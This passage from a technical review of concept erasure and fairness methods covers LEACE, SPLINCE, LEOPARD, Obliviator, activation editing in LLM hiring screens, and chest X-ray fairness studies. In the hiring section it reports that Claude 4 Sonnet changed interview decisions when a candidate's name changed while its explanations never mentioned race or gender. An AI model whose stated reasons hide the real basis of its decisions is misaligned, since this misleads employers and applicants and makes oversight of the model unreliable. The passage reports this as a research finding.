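r(Z) = Z − W⁺PW(Z − μ)

Here μ is the mean over all patients. W "whitens" the features, rescaling and mixing them until they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the direction in which the whitened group means differ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from the original features. For two groups it simplifies to

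r(Z) = Z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(Z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features.

For the four patients, μ = (1, 0) and δ = (2, 0). The two features have variances 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. The formula therefore replaces the first feature with 1 plus the second and leaves the second unchanged. Each man now has the same features as one of the women, and both features still vary with fluid.

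Setting the first feature to its average of 1 for everyone would also equalise the means. But the mean squared distance that patients move would be twice as large (2 instead of 1), and a disease head that relied on the first feature would give everyone the same score. LEACE avoids this by using the correlation between the features to estimate what the first feature would have been without the difference between the sexes. Unlike the residualization that Kim and colleagues used as a test, it can be applied to a new patient without knowing their sex.

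Belrose and colleagues tested the method on Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. After they erased gender from BERT's features, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased features, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap widened to 0.158. Erasure gives men and women the same mean features, so a linear score has the same average for both groups overall, but its average can still differ between male and female nurses, and a new classifier can therefore treat them differently.

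The guarantee is also exact only for the people whose data were used to fit the formula. He and colleagues estimate that for new people the squared difference between the whitened group means is about (d − 1) / (np(1 − p)), where d is the number of features, n the number of people used for fitting and p the share in one group. With 768 features and 10,000 people in two equal groups, this is 0.31, which would in principle let an attacker reach an AUROC of 0.65. A real attacker would do worse, because they would have to estimate the direction of the remaining difference from other data.

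### What SPLINCE preserves

LEACE takes no account of the target label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced a variant, now known as SPLINCE, that imposes two conditions:

Cov(r(Z), A) = 0 and Cov(r(Z), Y) = Cov(Z, Y)

The first condition is linear guardedness. The second means that, for a yes/no diagnosis, the average features of sick and healthy patients stay exactly as far apart as before, in the same direction. The two conflict only if the features' covariance with Y points along the same line as their covariance with A.

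Suppose only Man 1 of the four patients has an effusion. His original features differ from the average of the other three by (2.67, 1.33). LEACE shrinks this difference to (1.33, 1.33). SPLINCE preserves it by moving Man 1 and Woman 1 to (3, 1) and the other two to (−1, −1). This helps an existing disease head that puts a large weight on the first feature.

However, both methods give identical features to Man 1, who is sick, and Woman 1, who is healthy. For a yes/no attribute, LEACE and SPLINCE remove the same direction, so a linear head retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE tends to preserve accuracy better on Bias in Bios when profession and gender are strongly correlated, including for the group with the lowest accuracy. For a retrained head, any such gain must come from regularisation, which favours features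 that vary more. Holstege and colleagues leave open whether preserving the covariance guarantees good performance on the target task.

### Hiding the attribute overall or within each diagnosis

SPLINCE and LEACE both hide the attribute in the population as a whole. He et al. prove that this is incompatible with hiding it among people with the same diagnosis if the attribute and the diagnosis are associated and a linear head can still learn something about the diagnosis.

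The disease rates from the first section, 30% in Group 1 and 10% in Group 2, show why. Suppose a linear score averages 0.8 for sick patients and 0.2 for healthy ones in both groups. On average, the score then reveals nothing about a patient's group beyond what the diagnosis does. But because more of Group 1 is sick, the overall average is 0.38 in Group 1 and 0.26 in Group 2. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal.

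One way to equalise the averages is to lower everyone's score in Group 1 by 0.12. Sick patients then average 0.68 in Group 1 and 0.80 in Group 2, so the score depends on the group among patients with the same diagnosis. Another way is to separate sick from healthy patients three times as widely in Group 2 as in Group 1, but this also makes the groups differ within a diagnosis. The only remaining option is a score with the same average for sick and healthy patients, which is useless for a linear head. This is the linear version of the conflict between independence and separation. He and colleagues show that the conflict also applies to nonlinear erasure: if the features are fully independent of A, no score that predicts Y can be independent of A within each diagnosis.

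After the shift of 0.12, sick patients in Group 1 score only 0.48 higher on average than healthy patients in Group 2, down from 0.60, while sick patients in Group 2 score 0.72 higher than healthy patients in Group 1, up from 0.60. With 1,000 people in each group, there are 270,000 pairs of the first kind and only 70,000 of the second, so the losses in accuracy usually outweigh the gains.

### Chest tubes

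He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The target was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain air or fluid. A tube isn't a protected attribute like sex or race, but it reveals a patient's treatment, which a hospital sharing features for diagnosis might not want to disclose. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

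They computed features with RAD-DINO, fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained the attackers on another and tested on a third. The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network, and the main results use whichever did better on validation data. For the conditional AUROC, the attacker was also given the diagnosis.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
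| Tube, overall attack | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker could still identify tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, far above the 0.578 that He and colleagues set as the limit of chance variation. Yet the features had passed both of the usual audits. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the overall attack scored 0.804, below the imputation ceiling of 0.886, which is the score achievable from the diagnosis alone.

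This is good evidence of conditional leakage, but the exact figure depends on few patients. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and comparisons involving them make up just over half of the conditional AUROC.

With this limited protection, the linear pneumothorax head's AUROC fell sharply, from 0.907 to 0.731. As the theory predicts, 73% of the loss came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one. Before LEACE, the head detected pneumothorax better in patients who already had a tube (AUROC 0.95) than in patients who didn't (0.89), when each group was compared with patients who had neither pneumothorax nor a tube. After LEACE, the AUROC was 0.61 for patients with a tube and 0.81 for those without. The result for patients without a tube probably matters more to a clinic, because patients with one are already receiving treatment. That result fell by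 0.08, compared with 0.18 overall.

A neural network lost only 0.021, so the features still contained most of the information about pneumothorax, but in a form that a linear head couldn't use. A hospital can estimate the loss for a linear head before erasing anything. He and colleagues predicted a loss of 0.146 by comparing the two groups using only the original features, and the measured loss was 0.128.

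### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues then changed what the eraser removes. Task-conditional LEACE works in three steps:

1. Calculate the covariance between the features and the attribute separately among sick patients and among healthy patients.
2. Whiten the features and delete the directions of both covariances, which means at most two directions.
3. Reverse the whitening and apply the resulting formula to every patient.

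After the formula is applied, the two groups have equal mean feature values within each diagnosis among the patients used for fitting. The groups' overall means can still differ because their disease rates differ. Fitting the formula requires every patient's group and diagnosis, but it can be applied to new patients without either label.

The linear pneumothorax head recovered to 0.865, regaining 76% of what it had lost under LEACE, while the conditional AUROC stayed about the same. For patients without a tube, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.85, so the gain doesn't come only from the head using tubes as a shortcut. The overall attack improved from 0.804 to 0.857, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that the new method leaks more about individual patients.

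Neither LEACE nor the task-conditional version stops a neural network from recovering the attribute. The network's conditional AUROC was slightly higher after the task-conditional version than after LEACE, by 0.025 with DINOv2 features and 0.023 with BiomedCLIP features. The task-conditional version also has more to estimate and needs enough patients with and without the attribute in each diagnosis. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same features they released, a linear attacker scored 0.56 and 0.53 in the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.50 and 0.48 after the task-conditional version. Sampling error therefore doesn't fully explain the leakage that LEACE left.

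The results on CelebA's face photographs were weaker. Across 85 pairs of labels and four encoders, the conditional AUROC after LEACE was between 0.86 and 0.90, so erasure removed less than a tenth of the conditional leakage. The loss to linear heads from comparisons between groups was also small, at 0.011 to 0.014, so a better method could recover little. Task-conditional LEACE reduced the loss to between 0.004 and 0.007, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

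Most of the CelebA pairs were only weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third, the method recovered about two-thirds of the loss. In the least associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. A hospital therefore has good reason to use it only for an attribute closely tied to the diagnosis.

### How subtracting group means can add information

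Residualization subtracts each group's mean from the features of everyone in it. Researchers have proposed it, under the name orthogonalization, for protecting chest X-ray features, but He et al. found that it made the chest tubes easier to detect. The conditional AUROC of a neural-network attack rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

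For example, suppose a feature is 1 for every patient with a pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else. It reveals nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Its mean is 0.88 in patients with a tube and 0.11 in patients without one, and subtracting those means gives:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| No pneumothorax | −0.88 | −0.11 |

The group means are now both 0, so the feature is linearly guarded. But the four kinds of patient have four different values, so anyone can tell from the value whether a patient has a tube. The subtraction used each patient's tube status, which added that information to the feature. LEACE can't add it this way, because its formula uses only the patient's features.

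### Density matching: LEOPARD

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to stop nonlinear attackers as well by matching the groups' whole distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, projects the features onto a smaller number of dimensions, r, and uses gradient descent to find the projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between groups. The projection is orthogonal, so it preserves distances within the dimensions it keeps. A smaller r removes more of the attribute, but also more of the other information in the features.

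With the bell-shaped kernel that Saillenfest and Lemberger use, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between groups is zero only if their distributions are identical. A projection that made it zero for the whole population would prevent any attacker from inferring the attribute from the projected features. But training only reduces an estimate of MMD from a sample, and is not guaranteed to bring it to zero. The method also assumes that all the information about the attribute lies in a set of directions that can be deleted while keeping the rest. In practice, the projection often left differences between the group means, so they got better results by applying a version of LEACE first.

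On Bias in Bios, LEOPARD kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions and reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% for guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, gender accuracy was similar at 56.4%, but profession accuracy was 51.4%. On tweets, LEOPARD did worse than KRaM. Accuracy at predicting race, with dialect as a proxy, was 57.2% with LEOPARD and 53.7% with KRaM, while sentiment accuracy was 70.2% with LEOPARD and 73.9% with KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear projection when features encode the attribute nonlinearly.

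### Kernel dependence: Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, which reshapes the features with neural networks instead of projecting them. It measures the dependence between the features and the attribute with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance measures whether a feature rises and falls with the attribute, while HSIC adds up the squared covariances between a large family of functions of the features and functions of the attribute. In the earlier example where both groups have a mean of 0, Z does not covary with the group but Z² does, so HSIC can detect the difference.

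Each round has two steps:

1. Train a small encoder to reduce the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the HSIC with the original features high. If target labels are available, the loss rewards dependence on them too.
2. Find functions of the output that correlate strongly with the original features and the target, but not with the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round.

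If the family of functions is rich enough (a "characteristic" kernel), an HSIC of zero means that the features and the attribute are independent, so no attacker could infer the attribute from the features. As with LEOPARD, this applies to the HSIC of the whole population, but the algorithm minimises an estimate from a sample and may not reach zero. Akbari and colleagues also assume that any dependence is smooth, since no finite sample can rule out an arbitrarily complicated one.

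On Bias in Bios, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting gender almost to the level of guessing. With the best earlier method, accuracy stayed 8 percentage points above guessing on BERT's ordinary features and 14 points above after fine-tuning. Those earlier methods included KRaM, for which Saillenfest and Lemberger had measured accuracy only 3 points above guessing. Akbari and colleagues tried several attackers and reported the strongest, so better attacks probably explain part of the difference between the two papers' results.

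They also found that erasing race from tweets reduced accuracy more when race and sentiment were correlated in the data, and attributed this to biased estimates of HSIC. But even a perfect estimate wouldn't eliminate the loss, because when the two are correlated, removing all information about race also removes some information about sentiment.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC only for removal. Their encoder turns the original features X into erased features Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and the attribute together. The loss is

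reconstruction error + λ HSIC(Z, A)

Everything about the person except A has to go through Z for the reconstruction to succeed, and training needs no target labels.

The guarantee assumes that the original features are a function of A and some other information U, that U is independent of A, and that different combinations of A and U always produce different features. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, then Z contains all of U, and no other representation independent of A can contain more information about X. Simai and colleagues prove this for discrete variables and don't claim that training achieves both perfect reconstruction and independence.

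The assumption that U and A are independent is the most likely to fail. On Bias in Bios, U would have to include profession, which is correlated with gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when U and A are entangled, no method can both fully preserve U and fully erase A. In simulations, small departures from independence caused small losses.

The table compares the methods on BERT's features for Bias in Bios. The first two rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the others are approximate values from Simai and colleagues. Always guessing the most common answer gives 53.5% accuracy for gender and 33.5% for profession.

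| Method | Uses profession labels | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | No | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator | No | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator | Yes | 56% | 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | No | 56% | 74% |

The autoencoder's advantage over Obliviator is large, and it held for features from three other language models. With LLaMA's features, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender accuracy was still 63%, nearly ten points above guessing. The comparison with LEOPARD is less reliable because each team trained its own probes.

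All these gender accuracies were measured only with the attackers that the researchers tried. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful information, unless its designers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, features could hold an attribute in a form as hard to read as an encrypted message. All three nonlinear methods aim to make features independent of the attribute across the whole population, so He and colleagues' proof applies to them. When the attribute is associated with the target, the better these methods work, the more certain it is that any useful features they produce reveal the attribute to someone who knows Y.

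### Editing language models that screen job applicants

The same editing can be done inside a language model while it runs. It has to cover many layers, because later layers can recompute an attribute from whatever earlier ones retain. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited features to the second, fitted it again there, and so on. Removing part-of-speech information this way from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions had no effect. An older method that doesn't account for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24.

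Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited the representations of race and gender in models that decide which job applicants to interview. They gave each model real CVs with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate kept the racial difference in interview rates below 2 percentage points in the four open models. When they added details about the employer from company careers pages, the difference rose to 11 points in one of these models, Mistral Small 24B. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed similar effects. Whenever a difference appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

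Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written explanations never mentioned race or gender.

To find the direction for race at each layer, they averaged the model's internal activations over prompts about Black candidates and over prompts about White candidates. They divided the difference for each activation by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. At every word and every layer, they then replaced the activations v with

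v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If the midpoint is 1 and a CV's activations measure 3 along u, the edit sets that measurement to 1. They did the same for gender. An earlier version that set it to 0 left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced differences in interview rates to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all cases. It also worked when names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or at a mostly White one. Colleges differ in prestige and location as well as racial makeup, but Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using unrelated synthetic prompts that signalled race in other ways. The edit's success with colleges therefore suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

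General ability, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, fell slightly in three models and noticeably in the fourth:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The experiment measures the model's use of race directly, because only the name or the college changes between otherwise identical CVs. It doesn't show that the edit removed race from the activations. The formula rescales the activations to find u but, unlike LEACE, doesn't reverse the rescaling afterwards, so the group means can still differ. For instance, if the group means differ by 1 on each of two activations with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the edit leaves differences of −0.2 and 0.4, which a linear probe could still detect.

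Karvonen and Marks compared only two racial groups and two genders, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. The method also requires access to a model's activations. An employer who uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface can change the prompt, the approach that failed, but can't edit the activations.

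## What removal costs and when it improves fairness

Most of the removal methods described so far reduced accuracy. Better methods can shrink that loss, but when a disease is more common in one group than in another, no method can completely hide the group without losing some accuracy.

### A lower limit on errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large that cost must be. If a model's decisions are independent of A, then

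e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates in the two groups, and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each group that have the disease.

To see why, suppose the model flags the same share q of each group. In a group where a share π is sick, q − π equals the false positives minus the missed cases, both as shares of the group. The error rate is the sum of false positives and missed cases, so it is at least |q − π|. Adding the two groups' error rates gives e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁|. By the triangle inequality, the right-hand side is at least |π₀ − π₁|.

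Suppose 30% of one group and 50% of the other have the disease:

| Share flagged in both groups | Smallest error, 30% group | Smallest error, 50% group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If one group of 1,000 patients has 300 sick people and another group of 1,000 has 500, a model that flags 40% of each group flags 400 patients in each. This causes at least 100 false alarms in the first group and misses at least 100 sick patients in the second. Whenever the model flags the same share of both groups, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

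The overall error rate can hide this. Suppose the group with the 50% disease rate makes up only 1,000 of 10,000 patients. A model that flags 30% of each group could be wrong about only 200 patients, or 2% of the total, but those errors would be missed diagnoses for 40% of the sick patients in the smaller group. Training that minimises overall error favours this outcome.

The limit is lower if the removal is incomplete. Zhao and Gordon show that the error rates must sum to at least |π₀ − π₁| minus the total variation distance between the groups' features. For groups of equal size, that distance is Edwards and Storkey's 2a − 1, where a is now the accuracy of the best possible classifier of any kind. If a is 55%, the minimum in the example falls from 20% to 10%. If a is 60%, it falls to zero.

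The limit is also zero if both groups have the same disease rate. Removal can still reduce accuracy, for instance by damaging features that both tasks need, but there is no longer a difference in disease rates that makes a loss unavoidable.

The proof applies only to independence. A perfect classifier would violate independence here but still satisfy separation. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that it would also satisfy accuracy parity, meaning equal overall error rates. The proof is therefore not a reason to avoid hiding the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

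Zhao and Gordon tested gradient reversal on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. The error rates below are calculated from the sums and differences they report.

| Adversary's weight | Error, men | Error, women | Gap in share predicted to earn over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 20.0% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
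| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added about one error per hundred people. A weight of 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points and made predictions for women less accurate than assuming that no woman earns over $50,000, which would be wrong 11.3% of the time. These extra errors can't be due to the 19.7% minimum, because the ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5%.

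They also proved that hiding the group equalises error rates if the labels contain no noise and the same decision rule is best for both groups. Their experiment offers little evidence that this happens in practice, since the difference in error between men and women stayed between 10.6 and 11.6 points at every weight.

### Removal overall or within each diagnosis

In their paper on invariance, Parikh and colleagues compared hiding A in the whole population with hiding it among people with the same label. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert, and widened the difference in base rates by discarding half the positive cases in the group that had fewer. To remove A, they matched the groups' feature distributions using normalizing flows, which are networks with reversible layers. In the table, "probe" is the best AUROC for predicting the group from the features.

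| Dataset | Removal | Target AUROC | Probe | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Overall | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Within label | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | None | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | Overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch | Within label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
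| Edema (X-ray) | None | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema (X-ray) | Overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema (X-ray) | Within label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the first two datasets, overall removal produced nearly equal rates of positive predictions but reduced accuracy and made equalized odds worse. Removal within each label reduced accuracy much less and improved equalized odds on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 rows for a label.

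In the X-ray experiments, overall removal halved the equalized odds gap for edema and lowered the AUROC by just 0.01, and the results for cardiomegaly were almost the same. These results are more favorable than the paper's conclusion that overall removal is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods left some information about the attribute in the features. That may be true here too, since probes still reached 0.62 after removal. The two forms of removal left about the same amount of information about sex in the X-ray features but led to different gaps in decisions.

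Both forms of removal made the scores less comparable between groups. For edema, the gap between groups in how often a positive prediction was correct rose from 8 percentage points to 16 after overall removal and to 13 after removal within each label. Matching groups within a label can also hide real differences. If sick patients in one group usually have milder disease, matching them to the sick patients in the other group gives some mild and severe cases the same features.

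Removal within each diagnosis can still hold when disease rates change, which matters when a hospital adopts a model trained elsewhere. Suppose a disease becomes more common among women but looks the same on an X-ray. The features of sick women keep their distribution, as do those of healthy women, so if women's and men's features matched within each diagnosis before, they still do. An overall match is lost because the mix of sick and healthy women has changed. When Parikh and colleagues trained models on equal base rates and tested them on very unequal ones, the demographic parity gap after overall removal rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized odds gap after removal within each label went from 0.05 to 0.03.

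### Why removal can't improve the best prediction on familiar data

Developers usually test a model on patients from the same source as the training data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that in this setting removal can't be both effective and harmless. They divide an image into disease features and attribute features. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion belongs to the first kind and the colour of the surrounding skin to the second. They call data biased if the attribute features help to predict the label even for someone who already has the disease features. The proof has three steps:

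1. Removal is effective only if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute. If ordinary training keeps only information that helps to predict the label, this happens only when the training data are biased.
2. Removal is harmless only if the attribute features add nothing to the prediction on the test data, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once.

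The assumption in step 1 doesn't describe real networks well. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers encoded race even after training on faces of a single race. Jones and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a network has too little data or training, and that removal might then help by limiting what the network can fit. But even without the assumption, taking information away can't improve the best possible prediction for the same kind of patients.

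Removal might still help if the training data contain a bias that the test data don't. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Prevalence**: the disease is more common in one group.
- **Presentation**: the same disease looks different, perhaps because doctors diagnose one group later.
- **Annotation**: doctors label the same disease differently in each group.

To test these, they trained 660 networks on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs from five datasets, covering 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They introduced bias by altering half of the positive cases in one group. They discarded the cases to change prevalence, blurred the images to change presentation, and relabelled the cases as negative to change annotation. The test images were unaltered.

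Without added bias, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups in all 11 combinations. With added bias, removal helped the affected group mainly when the bias came from blurring and a network could easily predict the attribute from the image. When the attribute was hard to predict, removal substantially reduced accuracy in both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that such attributes are more entangled with the disease features, so the encoder can't discard the attribute without damaging those features.

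Removal also failed to counter faulty labels in the test with shrunken face outlines. Zhao and Gordon's limit might explain why removal failed to counter changed prevalence, but removal within each diagnosis showed the same trends, and the limit doesn't apply there. The researchers also treated the original datasets as unbiased, although disease rates and image quality probably differ between groups in those datasets too. When choosing the training settings, they judged removal by the adversary's own accuracy rather than that of a newly trained probe.

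### Correction at home and in new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues ran a larger experiment and reached a more favourable conclusion about removal. They used about 854,000 chest X-rays from six collections (one each from Boston, Stanford, Alicante and Hanoi, and two from Bethesda), 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye images.

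They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, to predict four labels: effusion, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly and "no finding". For each label they considered age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. They compared six training methods: ordinary training, two that reweight groups, two that use an adversary, and one that averages the network's weights over training. Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model classifies sick patients as healthy.

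Ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. For eye disease, the gap was 43 points between age groups but 3 between the sexes. For skin images, the gaps were under 2 points.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger fairness gaps. For the five combinations of label and attribute that Yang and colleagues highlight, the correlation between a linear probe's AUROC and the fairness gap ranged from 0.59 (pneumothorax and sex) to 0.82 ("no finding" and age). They take this as evidence that the networks use demographics as shortcuts. The evidence is suggestive, but the networks also differed in training method and settings, which could change both encoding and fairness. Age can also affect performance without serving as a shortcut, as it apparently did with acne.

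Correction worked well on new patients from the Boston collection. Ordinary networks trained to detect cardiomegaly had a gap of about 20 points between age groups. Gradient reversal and one of the reweighting methods could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

Fairer networks did worse on other measures. For "no finding", they had larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how closely a score matches the actual chance of having the condition. The correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Fairer networks also had lower average precision and F1 scores, both of which penalise false alarms and missed cases.

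The improvement in fairness often didn't carry over to other hospitals. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but the correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (effusion, by age) to −0.50 (pneumothorax, by sex and race combined). It was negative in five of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, and below 0.5 in three more. For example, a "no finding" network trained at Stanford treated men and women almost equally there. In Boston, its false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

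A hospital choosing a model for use elsewhere can't check its fairness there in advance. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules that use only Boston data to choose among networks with an AUROC close to that of the best ordinary network. They measured how much larger the chosen network's fairness gap was than that of the fairest available network, averaged over 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the least about the attribute gave smaller gaps outside Boston than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among training methods, gradient reversal did best on average.

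The p-values for these comparisons, some as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the strength of the evidence. They come from comparing sets of 1,000 averages, each calculated from a random resample of the same results, so more resampling would make them smaller. The evidence consists of 42 overlapping combinations, all based on networks trained at one hospital.

### How far the two experiments agree

In the two medical experiments, Jones and colleagues report accuracy in each group, while Yang and colleagues mainly report the gap between groups. Suppose a model misses 20% of sick men and 40% of sick women. If removal raises the rate for men to 35% and leaves the rate for women unchanged, the gap falls from 20 points to 5, even though diagnosis gets worse for men and no better for women. Researchers call this levelling down, and both papers warn about it.

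The two papers' results are compatible for patients like those in the training data. Removal narrowed gaps in the Boston tests while keeping AUROC similar, and neither paper shows that it reliably improves prediction for such patients. Both also find that results on these patients are poor predictors of whether removal will be worthwhile elsewhere.

The studies differ more in how promising removal looks in new settings. Jones and colleagues found removal most likely to help when the protected attribute is easy to predict, as sex and age are from X-rays. But they knew exactly which bias they had added, whereas moving between real hospitals changes the patients, equipment and labels together. The average over 42 combinations can't show which of these changes made weaker encoding an advantage. To settle whether patients benefit, a study would need to report whether the worst-served group's error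 rate fell in the new hospitals.

### Correcting the scores instead

A model can also rely less on a shortcut while its features stay the same. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays where 75% of patients with the condition had a chest drain and 75% of those without it did not. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern, but only 0.23, much worse than guessing, on images where the patients with a collapsed lung had no drain and the others did.

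Their correction adjusts scores to what they would be if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. In its simplest form, it divides the odds given by each score by the odds of disease in that patient's group. For example, if 75% of patients with a drain are sick, their odds are 3 to 1, so a score of 0.75 becomes 0.5. If 25% of patients without a drain are sick, their odds are 1 to 3, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.75, and the patient without a drain now ranks higher.

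After they recalibrated each group in a similar way, the network's AUROC was 0.73 on both kinds of image. Its features therefore already contained useful evidence of disease, and most of the problem was in how the head combined that evidence with information about the drain. The test set had only 100 images, although the figures are averages over ten training runs.

The correction requires knowing each new patient's group. It also discards useful information on images that follow the pattern, so the AUROC on those images fell from 0.995 to 0.73. If applied to age, it would remove a true difference in risk along with a false one.

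### Features made fair for one label

Organisations often want one set of features for many purposes. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) describe a company where one team removes an attribute and other teams then train their own models on the resulting features. Researchers usually test such features only on the label they used in training. Pouget and colleagues point out that this test can't detect features that are useless for anything else, because a single number holding the model's yes/no prediction would pass it just as well.

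The TransFair benchmark therefore adds four new labels to each of two datasets. One has census records of 183,896 Californians, with sex as the protected attribute and income above $50,000 as the training label. The other has 218,415 health records, with age over or under 60 as the protected attribute and the Charlson index, a measure of other illnesses, as the training label. The new labels' relation to the training label ranges from close to almost none. The study tested five removal methods, including normalizing flows, and measured fairness by demographic parity.

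All five methods did reasonably well on closely related labels and much worse on weakly related ones. On the health records, some of the supposedly fair features led to larger gaps between age groups than an ordinary classifier produced when trained on the original data.

Removal can improve fairness for the original label and worsen it for a new one when the remaining features are narrow. An ordinary classifier for the Charlson label has an age gap of 0.358, compared with 0.174 for one that predicts joint disease. Suppose removal cuts the Charlson gap to 0.20 but leaves features that contain only the Charlson prediction. A yes/no model for joint disease must then either give everyone the same answer or divide people exactly as the Charlson prediction does, with a gap of 0.20 instead of 0.174. This couldn't happen if the features were fully independent of age.

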